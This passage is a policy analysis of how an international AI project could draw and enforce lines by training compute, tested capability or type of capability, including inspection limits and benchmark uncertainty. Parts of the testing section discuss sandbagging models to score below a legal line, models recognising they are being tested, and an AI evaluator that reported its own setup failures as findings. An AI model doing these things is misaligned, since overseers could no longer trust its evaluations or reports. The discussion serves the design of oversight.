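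The finding matters more for predicting what happens after a line stops moving. Part of the historical trend came from developers training larger models each year, which got more out of the transformer. A developer held at a fixed line already has what the transformer offers at that size and can improve only through new methods or better data. The effect can be large. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that one series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A halving time measured while compute was growing may therefore be too short once compute stops growing.

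It is hard to tell how much too short it is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that compute explains most of the performance of the top models, while better methods matter much more for small, efficient models, which are the kind outsiders would build. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities rose in a recent year without much growth in training compute, and attributes much of the rise to better data.

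A compute line may also slow the discovery of new methods. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Small tests can miss such advances. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. Outsiders limited to small runs would see a modest improvement, while the consortium could discover the full effect. The line would then erode only as fast as the consortium's discoveries reached outsiders, so keeping its methods secret would matter about as much as where the line is set.

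### Gains outside the training count

A developer can also make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute.

Post-training is the best-known way that better methods erode a compute line. Epoch AI reports that Davidson and others estimated in 2023 that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Counting post-training compute toward the line does little about techniques that use hardly any. A model that was safely below the line in 2026 could be upgraded with such a technique in 2028, and its training compute count would barely change.

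Another way is to spend more compute at inference, meaning when the finished model is running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2025, can either answer at once or reason first. On the Artificial Analysis index it scored 41 without reasoning and 50 with it, as a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as a tenfold increase in training compute would have given them. (That figure combines the training that teaches a model to reason with the longer running time.)

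Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms account for about a threefold fall. More people can therefore afford to run models for a long time, which a count of training compute does not include.

If inference alone can make a permitted model dangerous, inspectors have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that monitoring use is much harder, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. But he adds that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

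Distillation from a larger model is the most awkward route for a consortium. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of the training compute. BERT was tiny by current standards, and the ratio may be quite different for a modern model. But if it held, a company limited to 10^24 FLOP could nearly match a consortium model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not lead to new ones, according to Epoch AI, so outsiders could not use it to overtake the best model they can query. Under a reserved line, that model may belong to the consortium. Several proposals promise to share the benefits of the consortium's work, and the obvious way to do so is to let the public use its models. Competitors could then train their own models on the answers.

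Aguirre's counting rule, which adds the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total, would put such copies above the line. But to apply it, an inspector would have to know where the training text came from, and a developer could mix the consortium's answers into trillions of tokens from elsewhere. The consortium could limit how many questions each customer asks, or offer narrow services such as drug design instead of a general assistant. Either choice would reduce the benefits that persuaded governments to join.

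None of these gains can simply be multiplied by the halving times in the table. MIRI's catch-up estimates already include some post-training and distillation, while Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled.

### Five years under a line at 10^24 FLOP

The MIRI agreement lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second and needs about five years to reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP. (The agreement's own estimate is two years, because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.) Few people would start a secret training run that long, so at first clusters of this size are unlikely to exceed the limit.

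Now let methods improve with a halving time of eight months, and suppose that the owners of the cluster can use them.

| Years since the start | Compute for the same capability (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 21 months |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 11 weeks |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10^21 | 10 days |

Over five years, the compute needed halves 7.5 times, which reduces it by a factor of about 181. A run that once took five years then takes about ten days on the same chips.

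Well before then, after about four years and five months, the run needs less than 10^22 FLOP. The treaty requires no report or approval below that figure, so a model that was on the edge of being prohibited when the rule began would by then be unregulated. If the need for compute fell tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, this would happen after two years.

Meanwhile, a company working openly at an unchanged limit of 10^24 FLOP could train a model equivalent to one that would have taken 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, about a third of the compute used to train Grok 4.

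### The floor

Under the formula, the line can keep falling indefinitely, but inspectors can enforce it only down to the size of the largest training run that someone could carry out in secret. That floor depends on how many chips people may keep without monitoring, how fast the chips are, and how long a secret run can last. For the same 16 chips running for a year, the floor is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

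A line that starts at 10^24 and halves every eight months reaches this floor in about a year and a half. The agency can keep lowering the line after that, and law-abiding companies and universities will presumably comply. But anyone willing to break the law can train above the line in private, and the capability they can reach will keep rising no matter how low the line is.

A line that starts at 10^27, the figure in Forethought's proposal, would take about eight years to reach the same floor. A higher line therefore stays enforceable for longer, but it permits far more compute from the first day. This trade-off gets little attention in the proposals.

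To lower the floor, the agency has to monitor smaller clusters. Cutting the limit from 16 chips to 8, which the MIRI agreement mentions as a possible revision, halves the floor and so gains one halving time, or eight months. Cutting it to one chip gains 32 months, or just over 14 if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year.

Each step also makes the inspectors' work harder. MIRI expects sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and sites with 10,000 probably easy too. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Small clusters are getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the price of computing power equal to 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to around $135,000 in five years.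 Eventually the agency would be inspecting home computers, which MIRI calls "certainly not morally desirable" and possibly not feasible. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The floor is less precise than the arithmetic suggests. A secret developer needs skilled people, good data and the latest methods, and will lose months to failed runs. A small cluster may also lack the memory for a large model, and Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible safeguard. But several hidden clusters could share a run, which would raise the floor.

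### Lowering or rewriting the line

The simplest correction is to lower the line on a fixed timetable. Existing proposals let an agency change the line but set no dates. With a timetable, companies could plan for the cuts, and the rule would stay about as strict as before even if the governments in charge could not agree. If the agency had to negotiate every cut, each delay would loosen the rule.

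A timetable that lowers the limit too fast does harm. If the limit halved every eight months, developers could use only about a third as much compute each year as the year before, and if methods improved more slowly than expected, their new models would be worse than their old ones. Work on useful models would suffer too. Existing models would remain in use, since a lower limit on training doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

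Progress is also uneven. The MIRI agreement cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of about 77 for the training runs of 2017, or more than four years of progress at the eight-month halving rate. A timetable drawn up beforehand would have missed such a jump.

An agency would therefore need to measure progress as it happens. MIRI's inspectors could do this for the runs they monitor. If last year's capabilities started to appear in runs a tenth the size, the inspectors would notice and could call for an early cut to the compute line. But they would see only the methods that developers choose to use in declared runs.

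Alternatively, the rule could state the line in effective compute. The legal number would then stay the same while the permitted FLOP fell. Outsiders would still quickly lose ground to an unrestricted developer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year from better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms together.

The hard part is measuring how efficient each developer's methods are. An agency might assign a factor to each technique on MIRI's list of approved methods and multiply the factors for every technique in a run. When Gundlach and colleagues tested this kind of arithmetic, multiplying the separate gains predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the actual factor was 7.9. The factors would also vary with the size of the run and the older method the agency chose for comparison. Distillation makes measurement harder still, because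 its gain comes from the larger model and is a poor measure of the training method's efficiency.

The agency could settle such disputes by testing the finished model and working backwards to its effective compute. But then the developer would not know before training whether a run was legal, and providing that knowledge was the main reason for using compute. The rule would in practice be a capability test with an extra calculation open to legal dispute.

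### Restricting research

The MIRI agreement tries to prevent better methods, which lowering the line can only respond to. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research that would let developers spread training over unmonitored sites, and work on better AI chips. A technical body would divide this research into a controlled part, which governments monitor, and a banned part, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

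Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in some organisations and protecting whistleblowers. An unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would also be evidence that someone had broken the rules. MIRI thinks this is manageable because few people work at the frontier. It counts about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. In the wider group, some 70,000 people attend the main conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge.

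Restrictions could greatly slow this erosion without stopping it. If they doubled the halving time to 16 months, matching the original 10^24 FLOP run would take about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP after five years. The 16 chips would need more than four months to do this, compared with ten days in the earlier example.

MIRI concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It would stop academics from publishing ordinary machine learning results and give governments a reason to question scientists about their work. Since 1946, the United States has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, even when private citizens produce it. It is still unsettled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive*, in 1979. A ban on AI research would cover many more people than the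 nuclear rule does, and most of them work on things with obvious civilian uses.

Whether a narrow ban could work depends partly on where progress comes from. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a few large advances matter most, and if such advances need large experiments, the compute line already blocks much of the dangerous research. Inspectors could then concentrate on a small number of projects. But if Epoch AI is right that most of the gain comes from better data, the ban has to cover much more. MIRI's definition of frontier methods includes data selection and generation, but thousands of employees improve training data a little at a time, and it would be very hard to say which of these improvements was illegal.

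Barnett lists other ways a ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments could hide classified programmes or refuse to prove that they have none. He still thinks some restrictions would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

A consortium's researchers would keep finding more efficient methods as they built larger models, and they might need those methods to make the models safe. Other countries would have to accept that one institution may do research that is a crime everywhere else. This difficulty does not arise under MIRI's treaty, which exempts no project.

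The ban also relies on people doing the research. Interviews and employment records would be little use against AI systems that can improve training methods themselves, so Barnett argues for imposing restraint before anyone builds such systems.

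## Lines drawn by tested capability

A line based on what a model can do still covers the same capabilities when training methods improve. If the law reserves every model that scores above a set level on a test, it covers such a model whether the developer used 10^27 FLOP or 10^23, and the agency does not need to estimate the halving time. The agency does need a measurement of capability good enough to justify taking a model away from its developer, and the measurements available in 2026 are rough.

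### A score on an index

*How to pace the US frontier* recommends something like the Epoch Capabilities Index for this kind of rule. It is by the AI Futures Project, a research group that also wrote AI 2040, a plan for pacing AI development internationally. The group proposes that the US government limit how much compute companies spend on developing new models, measure their best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the limits according to the scores. The group also considers letting companies use AI in their own AI research only if the AI scores below a set level on the index. The same kind of score could set the capability level at which a consortium's monopoly begins.

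The index turns results on 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. The method, which comes from Ho and colleagues, assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program looks for the values of all three that best fit all the known results together, so nobody has to rank the benchmarks by hand. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

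The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table compares some of Epoch AI's scores from the summer of 2026 with a hypothetical line at 160.

| Model | Index score | 90% interval | Against a line at 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | Probably above |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | Probably above |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | Probably below |
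| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | Below |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July version | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 | Below |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | Below |

Four models released by the start of August 2026 scored above 160, but all four have intervals that include 160. Three more scored just below 160, with intervals that extend above it. A court could not be confident whether any of the seven is above 160. Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, which equals five and a half months of frontier progress at 14 points a year.

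A model's score can also change slightly without anyone retesting it, because the program fits all the results together and a new model or benchmark can affect the rest. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 was at 166 and Astra was higher, apparently without any change to either model (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A legal line would have to use a frozen version of the index, or a lawful model could become unlawful because of somebody else's test results. But a frozen version would gradually run out of benchmarks that are hard for the best models.

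A single overall score also doesn't show what a model is good at. On software engineering alone, Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and Astra 164. An overall line at 165 would have reserved Astra and left Fable 5.1 open, while a software line at 165 would have done the opposite. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low overall score and still be very capable in its field. An overall index could miss a model built to automate AI research, for example. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests focusing the measure on risky capabilities.

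### The length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability as a length of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the AI is usually several times faster.

METR pays skilled contractors to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

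chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(H/t)))

where t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. With a horizon of five hours and an invented b of 0.6, the chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks of about one hour. A rule therefore has to specify the reliability as well as the length, because "one hour" and "five hours" can describe the same model.

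The lower figure is more useful to an employer who wants to delegate work without checking it. For a reserved line, the 50% figure seems safer, since someone with bad intentions can run a model repeatedly and keep the attempt that worked. Repeated attempts don't help on every task, though. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

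Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported from METR's November 2026 update that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models, meaning the length of the tasks they can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that still holds, raising a line by five points on the index would let outsiders build models that handle tasks about twice as long.

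The horizons of individual models are very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, a model of November 2025, a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4. The top of that range is nearly two doublings above the bottom, or seven months of progress at the current rate. That interval also assumes that the human times are right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the same analysis. Time horizons are therefore poor evidence of whether a particular model has crossed a fixed line, though they are good evidence of how fast the frontier is moving.

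Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Difficulty rises more steadily with length among longer tasks, so this matters little for a line set at today's level, unless difficulty turns out to level off again among the longest tasks.

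Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. The November update added some that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. A model with a one-week horizon may be unable to do a week of a researcher's work. A line at one week would still be reasonable if the feared harm consists of checkable tasks, as much of hacking does, but it would be too strict if the harm requires good research judgment.

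### Tests that a permitted model must fail

A line can also be a list of tests, all of which a permitted model must do badly on. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, has blanks for maximum scores on ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. A model crosses the line if it exceeds any one of these maximums, so a specialised model can cross it even if its average score is low.

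A company whose model exceeds a threshold score must test it more thoroughly. METR would have evaluators choose tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could do, then show that the model cannot do them. Skilled people would fine-tune the model, give it tools and try as hard to make it succeed as someone who had stolen the full model would. If the company cannot rule the ability out, it must put protections in place or halt development. Written definitions determine which abilities count as dangerous, but the developer always bears the burden of proof.

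Failing the cheap tests is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing them is hard to interpret. A model that answers questions about laboratory protocols well may still be unable to help someone make a weapon. METR's reference scores for these tests include those of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that scores 142.7 on Epoch AI's index. A line at o1's level would presumably reserve most of the good open models of 2026 to the international project, whether or not they are dangerous. As ordinary models improve, more harmless ones pass a fixed list of cheap tests, and the agency has to rely on the expensive tests to identify the dangerous ones.

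### Testing too late

Unlike a compute count, a capability test requires a finished model. This is a problem for a reserved line, because building the model is itself the offence. By the time of the test, employees may have used the model, or someone may have stolen it. The developer will also have paid for the training, and so will contest a result that puts the model over the line.

One remedy is to forecast the score from smaller models. Under METR's template, companies estimate how much compute it would take to exceed each threshold, and get a third party to approve a written argument that the next increase in scale will stay below the dangerous level. Suppose the line is an index score of 150, and a developer's training runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP produce models that score 124, 132 and 140. The score rises by 8 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so models should stay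 below the line up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But if larger runs gain 10 points per tenfold increase, a model would reach 150 at 10^25 FLOP, and a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, approved on the basis of the forecast, would cross the line.

Forecasts are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, which are the ones that matter most. Small models score close to zero on them, and scores that low don't distinguish a weak model from a slightly better one, so the developer has no trend to extrapolate from small runs. Forecasts also have to account for post-training.

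#### Checkpoints

The other remedy is to test the model while it is still in training, as MIRI's draft treaty allows. METR's template requires a full evaluation of any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and another every six months in case post-training has improved an existing model. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes a little over seven months, so the six-month rule would usually apply first.

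The first company safety frameworks had similar intervals. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's at every twofold, and Google DeepMind's, in 2024, at every sixfold. Anthropic's third version, published in February 2026, relies instead on risk reports every three to six months. A rule based only on the calendar is easier to follow, because nobody measures effective compute well, but a company could start and finish a large training run between two reports.

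Company frameworks have also been vague about what the tests must show. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that the thresholds are too loose to trigger anything. Reasonable people could disagree, for instance, about what OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" covers. He proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability, so that tests can detect them earlier. Earlier detection would help, but a line drawn at the components would also reserve models that never combine them.

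Checkpoint tests take time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, because about a thousand runs have to finish and people have to review the suspicious ones. A developer who keeps training during a two-week test can use about 15% of a three-month run's compute before the result arrives. Pausing avoids this but leaves expensive chips idle. An unfinished model may also look weaker than the finished one will be, so the testers would need to give each checkpoint some quick post-training.

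#### The size of the margin

Because tests are infrequent and imprecise, the legal line has to be some distance below the level that people fear. METR recommends setting the scores conservatively but doesn't specify them. The figures above imply a rough margin for Epoch AI's index. In the six months between tests, a developer keeping pace with the frontier gains about 7 points, and measurement error adds about 3. If the agency believed that danger began at 170, it would have to draw the line at about 160.

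On the October 2026 scores, that line would have reserved the leading models of three companies, even though Epoch AI scored none of them at 170. The 10-point margin equals almost nine months of progress. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 4 points, if testers could work that fast. Outsiders limited to less compute would also improve more slowly than the frontier, which would justify a smaller margin for them. Better tests therefore benefit developers as well as the public, because the agency can safely permit one more point of capability for each point of uncertainty the tests remove.

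### When a low score is worth money

Most published scores come from a period when developers wanted high ones. Epoch AI worries that some developers train models to do well on particular benchmarks, so that the index overstates the models' ability. A reserved line would reverse the incentive, because a company would earn far more from a model that scored just under the line than from one that scored over it. Methods designed to catch inflated scores would be of little use against deflated ones. The record of these tests so far is therefore little evidence of how well they would work as a legal standard.

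A developer could train a model to do badly on the relevant tests, a practice known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect it by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks, which should restore a hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of it. Both checks require deep access to the company. The group also wants some of the benchmarks to be private, which makes it harder to train a model to score low on them.

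A model may also behave differently in a test without anyone having intended it. The system cards that developers publish with new models now routinely discuss whether a model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of such awareness. These signs make good behaviour or a low score in an artificial setting weaker evidence about what the model would do elsewhere, though they do not prove that the model held anything back.

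#### Prompts, tools and budgets

A test measures a model together with the software around it. Before each evaluation, METR chooses a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step, and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. A model that was lawfully below a line when tested can rise above it if users later write a better scaffold. Extra computation has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which works longer on each answer, scores 161.7. A line at 160 would therefore permit GPT-5.5 but reserve GPT-5.5 Pro to the international project.

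Testers can also make mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. Astra allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. An inspector who made the same mistake could conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

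#### Running out of hard questions

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. A line at 80% would have separated the two models. But the benchmark cannot be used to set a higher line later, because every model better than Astra will also score 100%. OpenAI had to build new tests anyway, because the model might have seen some of the old flaws during training.

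Any plan to raise a tested line in steps therefore needs harder tests ready before each step. Supplying them is becoming difficult. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do, and by May it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. New benchmarks may also be faulty. Epoch AI graded four in October, verifying one and finding flaws in the other three.

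### Equal scores, unequal work

In November 2026, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, six models attempted tasks that Epoch AI's employees do, and people graded the results by the standard they expect of a colleague. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, but on these tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. No model met the standard for an employee on any task.

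A line just above their shared index score would have left both models open to everyone, although one was clearly better at research and analysis. A line just below it would have reserved both, the weaker one perhaps needlessly. The agency could protect itself by assuming that every model is as capable as the best one with the same score. That means a wider margin, and the burden would fall on developers whose models do well on benchmarks but badly at work.

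The size of the gap is uncertain. The October round had only eleven tasks, so two or three that happened to suit one model could account for a difference of 17 points. The previous versions of both models scored 65% in that round. The test also covers only one institute's work, and being good at Epoch AI's research is different from being dangerous. But the October results already suggested why such gaps appear. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, and benchmarks consist mostly of clearly defined tasks because they are easy to grade.

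An agency could instead set the line by work tests, which come closer than benchmarks to measuring what people worry about. But benchmark results are repeatable, whereas people have to grade work tests by hand, and a company facing a ban would challenge every judgment. A sensible agency would probably use the index for routine monitoring and work tests for models close to the line, and accept that decisions based on work tests will be partly a matter of opinion.

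### Compute first, then tests

The two-stage design that Transformer defends would spare most developers these tests. Applied to a reserved line, it would require no tests below a certain amount of compute, and a model above that amount would stay open to outsiders only if it passed. To avoid the timing problem, the tests would have to start at checkpoints during training.

Transformer would raise the compute filter if models just above it turned out to be harmless. This is risky when methods are improving, because a filter that only rises will let more capable models through untested.

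The filter can already select the wrong model. DeepSeek used about four times as much compute to pre-train V4-Pro as V4-Flash, yet the July version of Flash scored five points higher on the index than V4-Pro had in April. A filter at 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have selected the weaker model for testing and missed the stronger one, unless DeepSeek had added a lot of compute to Flash in the meantime. Transformer suggests counting reinforcement learning or inference as well, or also covering any model as capable as those above the filter, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge". The last option requires some testing of small models too. A few of METR's benchmarks would do for that, since they cost little to run compared with a full evaluation.

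| Error | Likely cause | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses a dangerous model | Better methods, distillation, uncounted post-training | The public |
| The test passes a dangerous model | Sandbagging, poor tools, a saturated benchmark | The public, with no way back if the weights are open |
| The filter selects a harmless model | A large but inefficient training run | The developer, in fees and weeks of delay |
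| The test fails a harmless model | A wide margin, or a high score with poor real ability | The developer, which loses its investment, and its would-be customers |

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 models exceed the filter and 10 of them are dangerous. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of the others, it stops 9 dangerous models and about 10 harmless ones, and misses one dangerous model. If the agency lowers the score at which a model fails until the test catches 99% of the dangerous models, it might wrongly fail 20% of the others, or 38 models. Whether stopping about 28 more harmless models is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed model could do. It would be worthwhile if that model might help a terrorist start a pandemic, but not if it would only write slightly better spam.

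Political pressure mostly favors leniency, because a company that wrongly loses a model knows exactly what it has lost and can hire lawyers, while the people endangered by a wrongly permitted model do not know they are at risk. The consortium has a monopoly to protect and so benefits from strictness. Neither side should grade the tests alone. Since the consortium is allowed to hold reserved models, it could take over a model that failed narrowly, study it for longer than any test allows, and return it if the result was wrong. The developer would then lose months rather than its whole investment. The agency would learn how often its tests wrongly fail harmless models, but it would still learn nothing about dangerous models that passed.

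## Lines drawn by type of capability

A model that is good at screening for cancer can get the same score on a general index as one that is good at designing pathogens. Some proposals would instead reserve particular abilities for the international project, such as doing AI research or helping to make weapons, and let anyone build models that lack them. Raising such a line means taking an ability off the list or defining it more narrowly.

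### MacAskill's two conditions

The philosopher William MacAskill applies the idea to a consortium in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note he describes as work in progress. He objects that earlier proposals, including his own, reserve everything above a compute threshold and so block the most useful abilities along with the most dangerous. He would instead give the consortium a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim at AI that can "meaningfully automate" machine learning research and engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

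AI research and development (AI R&D) worries MacAskill most because better AI can speed up further improvements to AI. Once AI can do all AI R&D, he expects developers to move quickly from systems they can easily control to superintelligence that they might not be able to control. Governments would have little time to respond, and a developer with a small lead could use it to gain decisive power over its rivals.

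He would have governments offer outsiders grants, prizes and purchase commitments for building helpful abilities, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. He thinks companies would accept this more readily than a blanket ban. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race, because they would already get many of the benefits.

Because a run must meet both conditions, the rule is looser than a plain compute line at the same figure. Forethought's draft treaty contains a version of the rule with the figure set at 10^27 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about half that much compute, and training the open models took far less, so their developers could have trained them specifically for AI research without asking permission. The second condition would matter for perhaps a handful of models. The treaty lets the project change the figure as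 methods improve.

### Permission or prohibition

MacAskill describes two versions of the rule. In one, a company needs permission for any run above the threshold. The project would grant it to companies it trusts that accept supervision and promise not to attempt any meaningful advance in automating AI R&D. In the other, companies need no permit, but it is a crime to make a system above the threshold that improves the automation of AI R&D. He calls the permit version more restrictive and the prohibition riskier.

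Suppose a company wants to use 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train a general office assistant. If it needs a permit, the likely mistake is that officials refuse or delay a harmless model, because they would be blamed for approving a dangerous one, while few people would miss an assistant that was never built. Requiring officials to trust the company also favours companies they already know. Permits can let dangerous models through too, because an assistant trained to write software may learn machine learning engineering even if the company keeps its promise not to pursue that capability.

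Without permits, the company can start training on its own judgment of whether the run is legal. If it judges wrongly, the model will have the prohibited ability before anyone objects. A cautious company might also abandon a lawful project because it couldn't tell where the legal limit was. MacAskill suggests auditing the model's abilities at regular intervals during training, or placing the project's supervisors inside the company. Either would catch some mistakes early, but the company would still decide by itself whether to begin.

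The proposals also word the restriction on automating AI R&D differently. Both of MacAskill's versions forbid *improving* that automation, presumably beyond what existing models can do. Under Forethought's draft treaty, overseers would check that developers are not giving a model the capability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D" at all. If the best existing models already do a fifth of a laboratory's research work, a new model that does the same fifth is legal under the first wording and probably illegal under the second.

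The first wording has its own weakness, because small gains add up. If each of ten successive models makes research 5% faster, and nobody considers 5% meaningful, research ends up 63% faster. An agency could prevent this by comparing every model with the models of a fixed date instead of with its predecessor.

The treaty clause also covers only AI R&D, so on its own it would let an approved company train a model that is excellent at designing viruses.

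### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre classifies systems by three broad properties rather than listing dangerous tasks. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight, or "can easily be made to". It has strong generality if it does things nobody specifically trained it to do and learns new tasks well. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

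In Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 was strong only in generality. Self-driving cars are autonomous but not general, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is intelligent but not general. Developers could freely train a system strong in one of these properties, would have to register a system strong in two, and would need a national authority to approve a safety plan for a system strong in all three. Aguirre would prohibit "any model that also exceeds" 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use. The word "also" suggests that the prohibition covers only models that have all three properties and exceed a compute limit, which would make it very similar to MacAskill's rule.

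GPT-6 Astra shows how hard even these definitions are to apply. It can finish checkable tasks that take a person about a working week, so it has strong autonomy, and it is at least as general as GPT-4. The evidence conflicts on whether it matches experts across a broad range. It does extremely well on benchmarks, but even its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short on all of Epoch AI's work tests. A regulator who relied on benchmarks would require approval for Astra, while one who relied on the work tests would only ask the company to register it.

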